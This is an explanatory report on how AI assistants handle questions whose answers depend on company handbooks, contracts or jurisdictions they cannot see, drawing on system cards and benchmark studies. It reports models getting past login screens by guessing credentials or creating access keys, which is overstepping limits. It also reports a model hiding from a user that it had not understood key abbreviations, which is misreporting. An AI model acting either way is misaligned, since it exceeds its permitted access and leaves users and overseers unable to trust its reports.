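# Recognizing when a question depends on local documents or conventions the model cannot see

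## What it means for an answer to depend on a document the model cannot see

Some questions have a right answer only within a particular organization or place. For example, how long an employee has to file a claim, or what a team counts as an "active customer", depends on a document someone there wrote. People now ask AI assistants such questions, often when the assistant cannot see the document. The assistant can usually still produce a plausible answer, because companies tend to have similar rules. Researchers have spent years studying the related problems of when a model should decline to answer, when it should ask the user a question, and how it should handle a question based on a false assumption, but their results apply only partly to this problem.

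Suppose an employee of Halden, a fictional company, asks a general-purpose assistant, "How many days do I have to file a Tier 2 exception?" Halden's handbook allows ten working days, but common practice elsewhere is thirty days. The assistant does not have the handbook.

The assistant might reply, "You usually have thirty days." This is a generic answer, meaning one drawn from common practice and given as if it settled a question about one organization. The word "usually" makes the sentence true, but the employee who relies on it and files on day twenty is too late. Or, if the company's name came up earlier in the conversation, the assistant might reply, "Under Halden's policy you have fifteen days from the date of the event." The model invented this rule, and the employee has less reason to doubt it than the generic answer because it names her company.

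A better reply would be, "I don't have Halden's policy on exceptions, and these deadlines differ between companies. Can you paste the section on Tier 2?" That reply combines abstention (declining to answer directly and saying so) with a clarifying question (one that asks the user for the missing detail or document). It takes the employee a minute. But an assistant that asked for a document before every answer would soon be useless, so it has to recognize which questions require one.

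### What a language model can read when it answers

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its developers then train it further so that the continuation is a useful reply to the user. When it answers, it can draw on two sources. The first is what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. The second is its visible context, which is everything it can read at that moment: instructions, conversation, attached files and search results.

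Halden's handbook is probably not in the model's parameters. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's web crawler does not open pages that require a password or a sign-in. Most companies keep their handbooks on such pages. The same card lists private datasets among the training material, so a handbook could still have been included, but it would be one among a great many and perhaps out of date.

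The model can therefore get the rule only from the visible context. The employee can paste in the page herself. Halden's IT department can write the rule into the system prompt, which contains instructions that whoever deploys the assistant places before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. The department can also set up retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and copies passages that look relevant into the visible context before the model answers.

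Retrieval only partly solves the problem. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, ran retrieval over commercial contracts and found that only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets of passages contained the definition the question depended on. An assistant with access to Halden's handbook can therefore still lack the definition it needs, while the pages it retrieved make it look better informed.

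### The locally dependent question and three conditions it resembles

A question is locally dependent when its right answer depends on a document, rule or definition belonging to a particular organization or place. This is true whether or not the model can see that source. If an employee pastes in the handbook page that answers her question, the question is still locally dependent, but the model can now answer it by reading the page.

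Wu and Xiao distinguish three reasons an answer can depend on the local document. The usual meaning of a word may conflict with the local one, the local boundary of a concept may be unknown, or the needed fact may lie outside the definitions. They offer these as an interpretation and did not sort their test questions by them, but the Halden question shows all three. "Days" means working days in the handbook, where many readers would count calendar days. "Tier 2" is the second level of something, but an outsider cannot tell what falls into it. The number ten appears in a rule rather than a definition, so a glossary of Halden's terms would clear up the first two points but would not give the employee her deadline.

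Other conditions also leave a model without a good direct answer, and they call for different responses.

| Condition | What a Halden employee asks | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Locally dependent question | "How many days do I have to file a Tier 2 exception?" | The handbook page |
| Public fact the model does not know | "What year did the current edition of the PDF standard come out?" | A web search; the answer is the same for everyone |
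| Ambiguous wording | "Does the limit apply to contractors?", asked about a pasted page that contains both a spending limit and a time limit | The employee, who knows which limit she meant |
| False presupposition | "When does our travel policy expire?", when the policy has no end date | Telling her that it does not expire |

These categories overlap. A town's parking rules are local, but they are also on the town's website, so an assistant that knows which town it is can settle a question about them with a search. The danger is that an assistant will treat the Tier 2 question as a gap in its public knowledge too. It will then search the web, find other companies' handbooks, and cite them for an answer of thirty days.

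An underspecified question leaves out a detail that the answer depends on. Ambiguous wording is one form of this, and the employee who asked about "the limit" can easily clear it up because she knows what she meant. The Tier 2 question can look like another form, since it does not even name the company, but the employee asked it because she does not know the missing detail. The usual clarifying question ("Which of these did you mean?") will not help her, so the assistant has to ask for a document, or for somebody who has it.

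The overlap with false presuppositions is the easiest to get wrong. A presupposition is something a question takes for granted. The question about the travel policy, for example, presupposes that there is a policy and that it expires. A model that can see the handbook can tell that the second presupposition is false, because the policy has no end date, and correct the employee. Without the handbook, the model faces an uncheckable presupposition, one that may be true but that it cannot verify because the evidence is outside the visible context. The Tier 2 question presupposes that Halden has such exceptions, that employees file them, and that there is a deadline. All three are true, but the model cannot verify any of them. A model that had learned to push back on doubtful premises might tell the employee that no such deadline exists, which would be worse than the generic answer.

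### Why people ask without noticing

The employee could have written "according to the Halden handbook". She didn't, because with colleagues she never has to.

Philosophers of language explain this with the notion of common ground, the information that the parties to a conversation take themselves to share. Two people can know the same thing without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred and Barney separately that she will be in town tomorrow. Both men now know this, but neither knows that the other does. If she had sent one message to both, it would be common ground between them. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) defines a proposition as common ground in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe this,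 and so on. On this account, a speaker presupposes whatever she believes to be common ground.

The employee can be mistaken about what she and her listener share. Stalnaker calls a context "defective" when the participants' beliefs about the common ground are not all correct, and he notes that a defective context may go unnoticed. The employee takes it for granted that she and her listener are talking about Halden's rules and that the listener can consult them. She would be right if the listener were a coworker at the next desk, but not if it were a model without access to the rules.

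Much of the common ground between people comes from belonging to the same community. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, calls this communal common ground and distinguishes it from personal common ground, which rests on experiences people have had together. Communities such as dentists or the employees of a firm also have their own vocabularies, and members assume that other members know the words. Clark argues that the only community an English-speaking chatbot shares with people is "English speakers", so a physicist will wonder whether she can talk to it about leptons. This would be too strong as a claim about what models know, because physicists publish and current models handle leptons without trouble. The argument holds much better for a company whose vocabulary is recorded only on its own servers.

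Such vocabularies develop without anyone planning them. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews research which found that pairs of people working on a task together settle on a shorthand, and so need fewer words for its parts and fewer requests for clarification. After a while, people stop noticing that they are using shorthand. *X-SYNTH* (2026), a paper on supplying models with workplace context, describes a seller who received an email with a contract attached and the subject line "Create FZ for PO". Inside the company, FZ stood for "Formal Zone", the term for filing a new business opportunity. Claude Opus 4.6, working without that background, flagged both abbreviations as unknown in its reasoning, but then reported that there were no new opportunities to file, without mentioning that it hadn't understood the abbreviations.

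An ordinary word with a special definition is harder to notice than an unfamiliar abbreviation. Wu and Xiao describe a distribution agreement that uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in its Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. When asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra answered incorrectly without the definition and correctly with it. The drafter wrote the reporting clause for readers who already knew the definitions, and nothing in the clause indicates that the word has a narrower meaning than usual.

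Listeners also tend to fill in missing presuppositions. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, observed that it is surprisingly hard to say something unacceptable because it lacks a presupposition. If a remark requires one that is not yet in place, "straightway that presupposition springs into existence", provided nobody objects. He called this accommodation. In Stalnaker's example, Alice says that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know that she had a sister, but he accepts it without question, which is reasonable because Alice would know whether she has one.

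A colleague at Halden who hears the Tier 2 question does the same. She may have forgotten that these exceptions have a deadline. Through accommodation, she accepts from the question that they do, but she has to open the handbook to find the number and read it out.

The first step works as well for the assistant as it does for the colleague. An employee of Halden is a decent authority on whether Halden has Tier 2 exceptions, and challenging her on it would be tiresome. The second step fails because the assistant has no handbook to open. Stalnaker discusses a similar case. Alice gestures toward several women and says, "She is the senior senator from California", and Bob cannot see which woman she means. He knows that she is presupposing something about who "she" is, but not what, so he has nothing definite to accept. Bob will notice the problem because no senator comes to mind. The model's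 problem is easier to miss because the model still produces an answer, thirty days.

*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection (2026)* uses the term Common-Ground Overestimation for proceeding as though knowledge were shared when it is not. In the Halden exchange, the employee overestimates what the assistant can see, and the assistant makes the same mistake by giving a generic answer. Language models seem prone to this. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites a comparison with human conversations in which models often presumed common ground where people did something to establish it.

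### Errors about the world and errors about the model's situation

In the June 2026 system card, Anthropic divides hallucinations, or answers that a model makes up, into two families. Factual hallucinations are errors about the world, such as a wrong date, a fabricated citation, or a failure to reject a false premise. Anthropic regards these as a problem of knowledge calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches what it knows. Situational hallucinations are errors about the model's own situation, such as behaving as though a tool were connected or responding to an attachment that nobody provided. Anthropic regards these as a problem of self-awareness.

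The Halden question involves both a fact about the world and a fact about the model's own situation. Halden's deadline is ten working days whether or not any model has read the handbook, so telling the employee she has thirty is a factual error. But more general knowledge would not help, and might even make the model more confident in the wrong answer. The model needs to recognize that it cannot read the document that settles the question.

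Anthropic's closest test covers missing references, which are things a user mentions that are not in the visible context. Its prompts name an attachment that is not there, refer to a previous conversation that never took place, or contain a template slot that nobody filled in. Anthropic says the honest response is to ask for what is missing. The Halden employee's message would belong in this set if she had written "see the attached policy" and attached nothing. But her question mentions neither a policy nor an attachment, so a model that has learned to catch every missing attachment can still answer "thirty days".

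Later in the year, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored models on "input hallucination", which covers inventing or misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages from the user. The made-up fifteen-day rule would count if the assistant claimed to have read it in the handbook, but the generic answer would not, because it doesn't misquote anything.

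Wu and Xiao sort errors differently, by what the answer is judged against. A factuality error conflicts with world knowledge, and a faithfulness error conflicts with the input the model received. They treat a missing local definition as a separate case, because only the full source document shows that the answer is wrong, and the relevant part of it is not in the input. The answer "usually thirty days" agrees with common practice and contradicts nothing in the visible context, so a grader without Halden's handbook would pass it on both counts.

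## How often assistants answer anyway, and why

Generic answers are hard to count because only the local document shows that they are wrong. Counts are clearer in tests where the missing item is easier to identify, such as an attachment the user forgot or a country she didn't name. None of these tests exactly matches the Tier 2 question, because in some the prompt refers directly to the missing item, and in others the question looks complete without it.

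### Forgotten attachments

Missing material should be easiest to notice when the user refers to it directly. Anthropic's missing-reference test, from the June 2026 system card, has 500 prompts in which the user does this. The score is the share of prompts on which the model doesn't invent the missing material. In a companion set of 500 prompts, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool for the job. A response fails this second test if it leads the user to believe that a tool ran and makes up the output.

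| Model | Missing references | Unavailable tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 87% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 94% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 89% |

Mythos 5 made something up on about 90 of the 500 missing-reference prompts, compared with about 30 for Mythos Preview, an earlier model. With 500 prompts, a score near 82% is uncertain by roughly three points either way, so the gap between Mythos 5 and the others is more than noise, but the differences among the other three may be noise. Fable 5, the public version, is the same underlying model with extra safeguards against misuse, so it presumably does the same.

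According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 fabricates when the necessary context is absent because it is more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline. The same inclination helped on closed-book questions, which a model has to answer from memory. Mythos 5 answered more of them correctly than earlier Claude models did on three of four benchmarks, whereas Opus 4.8 had improved mainly by abstaining when it was unsure.

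A general inclination to answer fits the comparison with Opus 4.8, since Mythos 5 attempts more and fabricates more on both sets. The comparison with Mythos Preview is harder to explain. The two models gave wrong answers to closed-book questions at similar rates and did about equally well with unavailable tools, but Mythos 5 failed three times as often on missing references. A general inclination to answer should have hurt it on the tool test too, so something specific to missing text probably changed as well.

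In another test in the same card, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the exact command to run a program that had not appeared in its training data, with no way to look the program up. Mythos 5 never gave a confident wrong answer. In a second version, the model had tools for checking, and the user quoted a teammate's example that was subtly wrong. Mythos 5 was more likely than Opus 4.8 to run the teammate's command first and correct itself afterwards, while Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first. So Mythos 5 can recognize that it doesn't know something, but it does so less reliably when the prompt gives it something plausible to continue from, such as a colleague's example or a mention of an attached report.

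Every prompt in the missing-reference set lacks something, so a model that asked for a document every time would score 100%, and the test cannot show whether a model asks when it doesn't need to. The prompts also mention what is missing, unlike the Tier 2 question, so even a score of 94% is weak evidence about how a model handles questions like that one.

Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists no missing-reference test in its honesty section, which covers factual recall, honesty under pressure, self-recognition bias and the copying of answers. The nearest evidence is the input-hallucination score from an automated audit. In about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, an investigator model probes the model under study and a judge model scores its behaviour. Mythos 5.1 invented inputs significantly less than earlier models did. The judge scores nearly every session on nearly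 every measure, even when there was no input to invent. Anthropic therefore advises using the scores to compare models and not as rates, so this result can't be compared with the 82%.

On closed-book questions, however, Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. If the same tendency to answer caused both behaviours, it should also have invented inputs more often. The tests are too different to settle this, but a developer can apparently reduce one kind of invention while its model answers more readily elsewhere. Anthropic has since replaced these models with the ones in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, dated November 9, 2026.

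### Unnamed countries

When a user forgets an attachment, the mention of it shows that something is missing. When she asks about unemployment insurance without naming her country, only knowledge of the subject reveals that the answer depends on the country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested how models respond to such questions. It cites a report that accountants in Canada spent part of the 2026 tax season correcting AI-generated advice that applied US tax rules.

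The study used 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", with anything that would identify a country removed. A bilingual researcher produced each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese. Seven models received every prompt in both languages under three system prompts, which gave 2,520 responses. Four of the models came from US developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). An annotator who could not see which model had written a response labelled it by the country whose rules it assumed, or as comparing several countries, staying general, or failing to answer.

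In this audit, 74.5% of responses to English prompts adopted a US framework, and 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts adopted a Chinese one. These figures are likely to be quoted often, but both come from the condition in which the system prompt demanded a single answer. Pooling the seven models in the same way for the other two conditions gives rather different results.

| System prompt | English prompts answered under US rules | Chinese prompts answered under Chinese rules |
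|---|---|---|
| None added | 23.6% | 51.0% |
| Answer "directly and concisely" | 25.2% | 45.2% |
| "Give only one answer" | 74.5% | 53.3% |

In English, about seven in ten responses compared several countries or stayed general when the prompt didn't demand a single answer. Demanding one tripled the share that assumed US rules. In Chinese, about half of the responses assumed China without this instruction, and adding it hardly changed the overall share. For the Chinese-developed models, however, the instruction reduced China-specific responses in Chinese from 61.7% to 46.1% and raised general ones from 17.8% to 47.2%.

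Under each of the three system prompts, all seven models assumed China more often when the prompt was in Chinese and the United States more often when it was in English. The size of the effect varied by model. Across the three system prompts, GPT-5.4 assumed US rules for 25% of English prompts and Gemini 3 Flash for 54%.

These are rates of assumption, not error, because the prompts had no real user behind them and an answer about US law might have been exactly what an American wanted. Wrong answers go to people whose language doesn't match their location, such as a Chinese speaker living in Germany. Wang and Suresh had no label for responses that asked which country the user meant, so the audit doesn't show how often models ask. The prompts were bare noun phrases, which may invite an encyclopedia-style overview more than a real question would. The labels were reasonably consistent. A second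 coder relabelled 150 responses and agreed with the first on 83% of them.

An assistant that noticed the question didn't specify a country would have little left to work out, because the law is public, like a town's parking rules.

### Research agents that search without asking

Searching might solve the problem, since it gives an agent a chance to discover what it lacks. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined this in deep research agents, which run a series of searches and write a long report.

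They began with what people leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used an agent called DR Tulu for two weeks on questions from their own work. When a report wasn't what they wanted, they rewrote the question and tried again. This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions, and in 176 of them the final question included information missing from the first. In 45% of those pairs, the first question lacked a limit of scope, such as a period or a population; in 37%, a precise technical term; and in 33%, a preference about the answer. Some first questions lacked more than one of these.

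The team then had a language model remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. They gave both versions to DR Tulu, to another specialized agent called Tongyi DeepResearch, and to GPT-5.4 running with DR Tulu's tools. GPT-5.4 mini sorted the responses to the stripped questions into those that asked the user for clarification, those that stated an assumption and went on, and those that showed no sign of noticing anything missing. Its labels had closely matched human labels on about 192 responses. The table shows the range of results across the three benchmarks for questions that had lost every removable detail.

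| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | No sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |

These were the most damaged questions. When only the scope was missing, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch never asked for clarification, and GPT-5.4 asked at most 1.7% of the time.

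Answers to the fully stripped questions scored between 26% and 65% lower when graded on how well they met the original request. A reader would find this decline hard to see. For the two agents that cite their sources, the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them did not change significantly. One original question was about nebulized tranexamic acid, a drug, for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu's report shifted toward bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

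More searching did not make up for what had been stripped from the questions. With these questions, the agents' search queries contained fewer of the user's words and more words that did not appear in the question, earlier searches or documents already found. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were drawing on what they had learned in training. The agents retrieved more new documents but made no greater use of them in later searches, so in effect they were researching their own guess about what the user meant.

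The "no sign of noticing" column overstates the failure somewhat. Nobody reading the question about the benefits and risks of nebulized tranexamic acid could tell that the person asking had tonsillectomies in mind. An agent that answers it as written has arguably done nothing wrong, but it was graded against a request it never saw. The Tier 2 question also reads as complete, but a model can know in advance that a deadline for filing an exception is the sort of thing a company decides for itself.

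In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of the gap. This doesn't mean that stating the assumption did harm. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed the gap mainly where it was large, so those reports would have been worse anyway. Stating an assumption also tells the reader what to check, a benefit this grading leaves out.

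### Unfamiliar abbreviations

Models sometimes notice that they don't know a local term and answer anyway. In *X-SYNTH*, Claude Opus 4.6 searched a log of a seller's activity for opportunities. The log included the seller's email with the subject line "Create FZ for PO". Claude followed the rest of the thread and flagged both abbreviations as unknown, but still reported that there was nothing to file.

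Here the model answered anyway, reporting "no new leads". A seller who reads that has no reason to suspect that the model couldn't understand the subject line. The task may have encouraged this, since recommending zero opportunities was always acceptable and the scoring gave no credit for asking what FZ meant. Other researchers have also found models that recognize an ambiguity but don't ask about it.

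Workfabric AI, the company behind the paper, built a system for this task that worked out the meaning of FZ from 47 of the seller's earlier interactions and recommended filing the opportunity. The seller's company therefore had the information, but it wasn't in the material given to Opus 4.6.

The trace is a single example, and the paper's totals give little indication of how common such cases are. Over 302 cases from five employees of one large company, Opus 4.6 working alone found 20 of 210 real opportunities and proposed 50 false ones. With Workfabric's system, it found 130 and proposed 30 false ones. The 90.5% that the paper's abstract reports as the unaided model's false lead rate is actually the share of real opportunities it missed; 50 of its 70 proposals, or 71%, were false. The paper attributes much of the gap to company vocabulary but doesn't count how many misses vocabulary caused.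 In its other detailed example, the model missed an opportunity for a different reason: it saw only one day of activity, and the evidence had built up over four.

### Why a guess often works

The simplest explanation is that guessing is often good enough. Wen and colleagues removed details from questions, and assistants still answered some of them well. DR Tulu earned full marks on a question about how the drug methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema, with or without the words about severity, because its answer covered severe cases anyway. In another case, replacing "sodium hydroxide" and "zeolite" with vaguer terms raised the score. When GPT-5.4 answered questions from ScholarQA-Bench, one of the three benchmarks, removing any single kind of detail made no significant difference.

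The same goes for local rules. Suppose seven companies in ten give employees thirty days to file an exception. An assistant that always says "thirty" will be right for seven employees in ten, and few of them will ever learn that it was guessing. Asking every employee for the handbook would annoy all ten to help three, which might not be worthwhile for a low-stakes question. But the model gives those three the same answer in the same tone, so they have no way to tell that their company's rule is different.

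But this can't be the whole explanation, because models also guess when they have almost no chance of being right. A forgotten attachment has no usual content to guess from, yet Mythos 5 still invented something in 18% of Anthropic's missing-reference prompts. In these cases, as with the thirty-day answer, the model can easily write something plausible. A language model has been trained on many quarterly reports and can produce a convincing summary of one that doesn't exist. It has much less to draw on for the exact command of an unknown program, and in that case Mythos 5 said it didn't know. The same difference could explain why "days" in the Tier 2 question is easier to overlook than "FZ".

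### What users leave out, and what models read into it

Models would have fewer gaps to fill if people supplied more details. In the DR Tulu logs, researchers writing about their own work, for an agent they knew to be a machine, still left out the period, the population or the technical term. We can't tell from the logs whether they thought the agent would somehow know these things or hadn't realized that they mattered, because either would lead to the same first question. The logs also come from only three people, and the comparison used only conversations in which a first attempt had failed, so they show which details are missing in those cases but not how often people leave details out.

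The employee at Halden probably makes both mistakes, overestimating what the assistant can see and not considering that other companies have different rules. A warning in the interface that the assistant can't see company documents would help with the first mistake but not the second.

Models also pick up signals that users never meant to send. The Chinese speaker in Germany wrote in the language she found comfortable, and the model treated it as a clue to where she lives. Wang and Suresh suggest several possible causes. Much of the English text that models learn from comes from the United States, so a phrase like "income tax" will often have appeared near the names of American agencies. Chinese terms may appear mostly alongside mainland Chinese institutions. The people who rate answers during training may also share American assumptions, and companies that serve models may add hidden instructions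 about location. The audit can't separate these causes, but in each case the model may fill the gap with a guess based on an irrelevant cue, and the answer won't mention the cue.

### Instructions and training that favor an answer

A one-line instruction from whoever deploys an assistant can make it guess more often. In the jurisdiction audit, the instruction "Give only one answer: state your single best response" tripled the US-specific answers, and a company might well write something similar to stop its assistant from rambling. The milder instruction to answer directly and concisely had little effect on how often models picked a country. An IT department can therefore probably get short answers without forcing a guess, as long as it lets the assistant say that the answer depends on something.

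Agents often answer anyway even without such an instruction. Wen and colleagues put nothing in the system prompt about missing information, and their agents mostly went ahead. Training may partly explain this. GPT-5.4 and DR Tulu used the same tools within the same framework, yet GPT-5.4 asked for clarification at least twelve times as often when questions were fully stripped. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch are smaller models trained specifically for deep research, and developers typically train and test such agents on complete questions. An agent that has seen only complete questions has had no chance to learn to recognize incomplete ones. The comparison can't prove that training is the cause, because the models differ in other ways too. The public version of DR Tulu also can't take a follow-up message, so a user couldn't answer a clarifying question from it.

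Anthropic found a more direct example of training that rewards guessing while training Mythos 5.1 to operate computers through their graphical interfaces. A small fraction of the tasks opened on a login screen and gave the model no valid credentials. The sensible response would have been to say so, but the scoring favored runs in which the model got past the screen by trying common combinations such as "admin" and "admin123" or, in more extreme cases, by creating new access keys. Anthropic then built a separate evaluation from environments that had not shown this flaw in training and ran its production models on it. Every model tried to guess the credentials in every run.

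A password is a local fact that general knowledge can't supply, and the person who set the task is the one to ask. The models guessed anyway, after training in which guesses had sometimes been rewarded. Grading that gives credit for lucky answers and none for abstaining could have the same effect on ordinary questions. The Halden case is worse because the model gets no feedback on its guess. A wrong password fails immediately, but a wrong deadline doesn't fail until after the conversation is over, when the employee files her exception on day twenty.

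## Spotting a local rule or definition in the wording of a question

The wording of the Tier 2 question suggests that common practice might not settle it, because companies number their own tiers. An assistant can catch many locally dependent questions from cues like this before it searches for anything. When it finds a cue, it checks whether the right answer could differ between organizations or places. If so, it considers which document would settle the question and whether that document is public.

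### Cues and what they are worth

| Cue | Example | What it is worth | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our" or "we" | "What is our notice period?" | A lot: the answer belongs to the user's own group | "How old is our galaxy?" |
| A definite phrase with nothing to refer back to | "Does the policy cover taxis?" | A lot, if the conversation doesn't show which policy | "How far away is the moon?" |
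| An unexplained acronym | "Who approves an FZ?" | A lot if the acronym is unfamiliar | "How do I open a PDF?" |
| A numbered tier, level or pillar | "Who signs off on Level 3?" | A fair amount: somebody drew up the scheme | "What is Tier 1 capital?", a term from banking regulation |
| A capitalized ordinary word | "When does the Term end?" | A lot in a contract, little in a chat | Headings and product names |
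| A verdict word | "Am I eligible for a refund?" | Some: a rule decides, but it may be a public law | "Am I allowed to divide by zero?" |

The word "we" refers to a group without identifying it. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026), which measures how confusing wording affects language models, includes a rubric for queries that depend on "here", "now" or a situation the speakers share. One of its positive examples is "Is that really how we want to do this?"

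A definite phrase such as "the park" is a cue only if the conversation hasn't already established what it refers to. For *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), annotators wrote deliberately ambiguous questions by picking a type of thing and asking about one without naming it, as in "What are the park's opening hours?" The researchers then added these questions to the ends of existing conversations and discarded some of the results because earlier turns happened to reveal which one the user meant.

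Acronyms can have many meanings even within one industry. A prompt in *DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation* (2025) asks a model what "EP" stands for in a French railway text and lists at least eleven possible meanings, including a public inquiry, a private siding and a project team. An assistant with access to company data can narrow the choice. *ECLAIR* (2025) describes an Adobe assistant for business users that responds to the query "ABC" by asking whether the user means the dataset or the segment. A general-purpose assistant could only ask what ABC is.

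Capital letters matter most in contracts, which define their capitalized terms. In one contract that Wu and Xiao used, "Term" means the period from the Signing Date to the End Date. GPT-5.6-terra misread both "Term" and "Trademarks" without their definitions. People often skip capitals when typing into a chat window, so a lower-case word is no evidence that the usual meaning applies.

Cues also produce many false alarms. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) ran simple filters over a log of 10.4 million search queries to find visibly incomplete or unclear ones. Of the 6,336 flagged queries they reviewed, only 1,511, or 24%, were ambiguous in that way. The filters weren't designed to find company rules, so the rate may not carry over, but an assistant that asked for a document at every "the" or "we" would probably ask too often. It should treat a cue as a reason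 to check further.

### The substitution test

A question is locally dependent if the right answer could be different for someone at another organization, or in another place, who asked it in the same words. *SituatedQA* (2021) used an early form of this idea, pairing each question with a date or a place and defining the correct answer relative to that context.

However, the answers have to conflict, not just vary. Lee and colleagues contrast "What is the capital of Georgia?", where Tbilisi and Atlanta can't both be right under one reading, with "Where is the Colosseum?", where Rome, Italy and Europe are all true. By the same reasoning, a Halden employee's deadline can't be both ten working days and thirty days, so an assistant needs the handbook to state it. The assistant can help her word an exception request without the handbook, since many different suggestions would be good.

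Lee and colleagues built a system that automatically checks for conflicting answers. A language model generates up to ten different answers, a second model checks whether the answers in each pair contradict each other, and a classifier uses the pattern of contradictions to decide whether the question is ambiguous. This works when the first model can generate the competing answers. For the Tier 2 question, it might produce only "thirty days", leaving no contradiction to find. The assistant therefore needs to consider whether companies set such deadlines for themselves, which it can do without information about any particular company's deadline.

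Two projects from 2026 include written tests for whether a question's answer depends on the country. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages and had GPT-5.5 sort them by the kind of regional knowledge they require. A question is "region-conditional" if people could plausibly ask it in several regions and get different correct answers "because local rules differ". Typical examples are questions about speed limits, voting ages and licensing requirements. The instructions put this check before the checks for universal facts and for facts about one place.

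People can apply the label fairly consistently. According to the paper's appendix, two annotators independently sorted 100 questions into the four categories and agreed on 76. GPT-5.5 gave the same label on 68 of those 76.

The label doesn't show whether anything is missing, though. "What is the voting age in Brazil?" is region-conditional because voting ages differ, but it names the country and the answer is public. The procedure therefore needs a further step. *INCLUDE-2.0* has a milder version of it, which takes questions with one fixed answer about a particular place and separates facts that major English-language references document from facts found mostly in local sources. The four commercial models that Romanou and colleagues tested scored 14.5 points lower on average on the local facts, and a company handbook is even harder to reach than those local sources.

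The other project, *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), grades answers. It collected 3,077 information-seeking queries that real users had sent to chatbots, and scored new responses from three models. One criterion checks whether a response assumes a US context. The grader first looks for explicit signs of a country in the query, such as a place name, a currency or a program like Medicare or the NHS. If there are none, the grader treats the jurisdiction as unknown, and a response fails if it presents American agencies, laws or dollar limits as though they applied everywhere. It passes if it prominently says that the information is specific to the US, or if the content is universal.

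The rule does not list the query's language as a sign of the user's country, so a question written in English is not evidence that the user is American. The jurisdiction audit described earlier found that models do treat language as such evidence. An IT department could adapt the rule by replacing the country with the company. A response would then fail if it stated common practice as the user's deadline when the visible context did not contain the company's rule.

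About 9% of responses failed this criterion. The failure rate is probably higher for locally dependent questions, because the set also contains queries such as "Foods high in protein", where few answers would mention a jurisdiction. The criterion was also hard to apply. When two of the paper's authors graded a sample by hand, their agreement on it was only 0.28 before they discussed their disagreements and 0.40 afterwards, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both were the lowest figures among the five criteria for which Ceron and colleagues report agreement. Anyone adapting the rule will probably need to write out many borderline cases.

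### What a classifier for underspecified questions finds

A developer can ask a language model whether a question is complete instead of writing out cues and tests. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a short prompt to have a model give some reasoning and then label a question "fully specified" or "underspecified". The question in their title, from a set of real Google searches, doesn't specify which championship, which year or what counts as rich.

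Ten open models judged whether each of 855 questions was underspecified. Earlier projects had labelled about half of the questions as underspecified. Qwen3-4B, one of the smaller models, did best overall and was right 71% of the time. It was right 77% of the time on another 150 questions, whose labels had been checked by an author trained in linguistics.

Huang and colleagues then ran this classifier on 3,824 questions from four standard test sets for models. It flagged between 15.9% (TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions) and 53.4% (FRAMES, whose questions take several steps to answer) of the questions in each set. These shares are rough. If the classifier wrongly flagged 29% of complete questions in every set, it would have flagged about 29% of TriviaQA even if every question there were complete, but it flagged only 15.9%. Its error rate must therefore vary between sets, so nobody can use its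 overall accuracy to correct the shares. Some flags also look doubtful. One FRAMES question asks who developed a vaccine against the disease that killed a certain composer's father. The classifier flagged it as underspecified because historians dispute the cause of death, but the wording is complete.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did worse on the flagged questions than on the rest. To test whether missing details were responsible, Huang and colleagues had each model rewrite the flagged questions to include those details, then gave the new versions to the other model. Scores, measured by word overlap with the reference answer, rose in seven of eight comparisons. On the Google searches, GPT-4o's score rose from 37.0% to 57.3% and Gemini's from 38.8% to 50.0%. Gemini's score on TriviaQA fell from 76.0% to 74.4%, but it rose when language models judged the answers instead.

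The rewriting models knew which details to add because they had seen the correct answers, which an assistant talking to a user does not have. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the gains as an upper bound.

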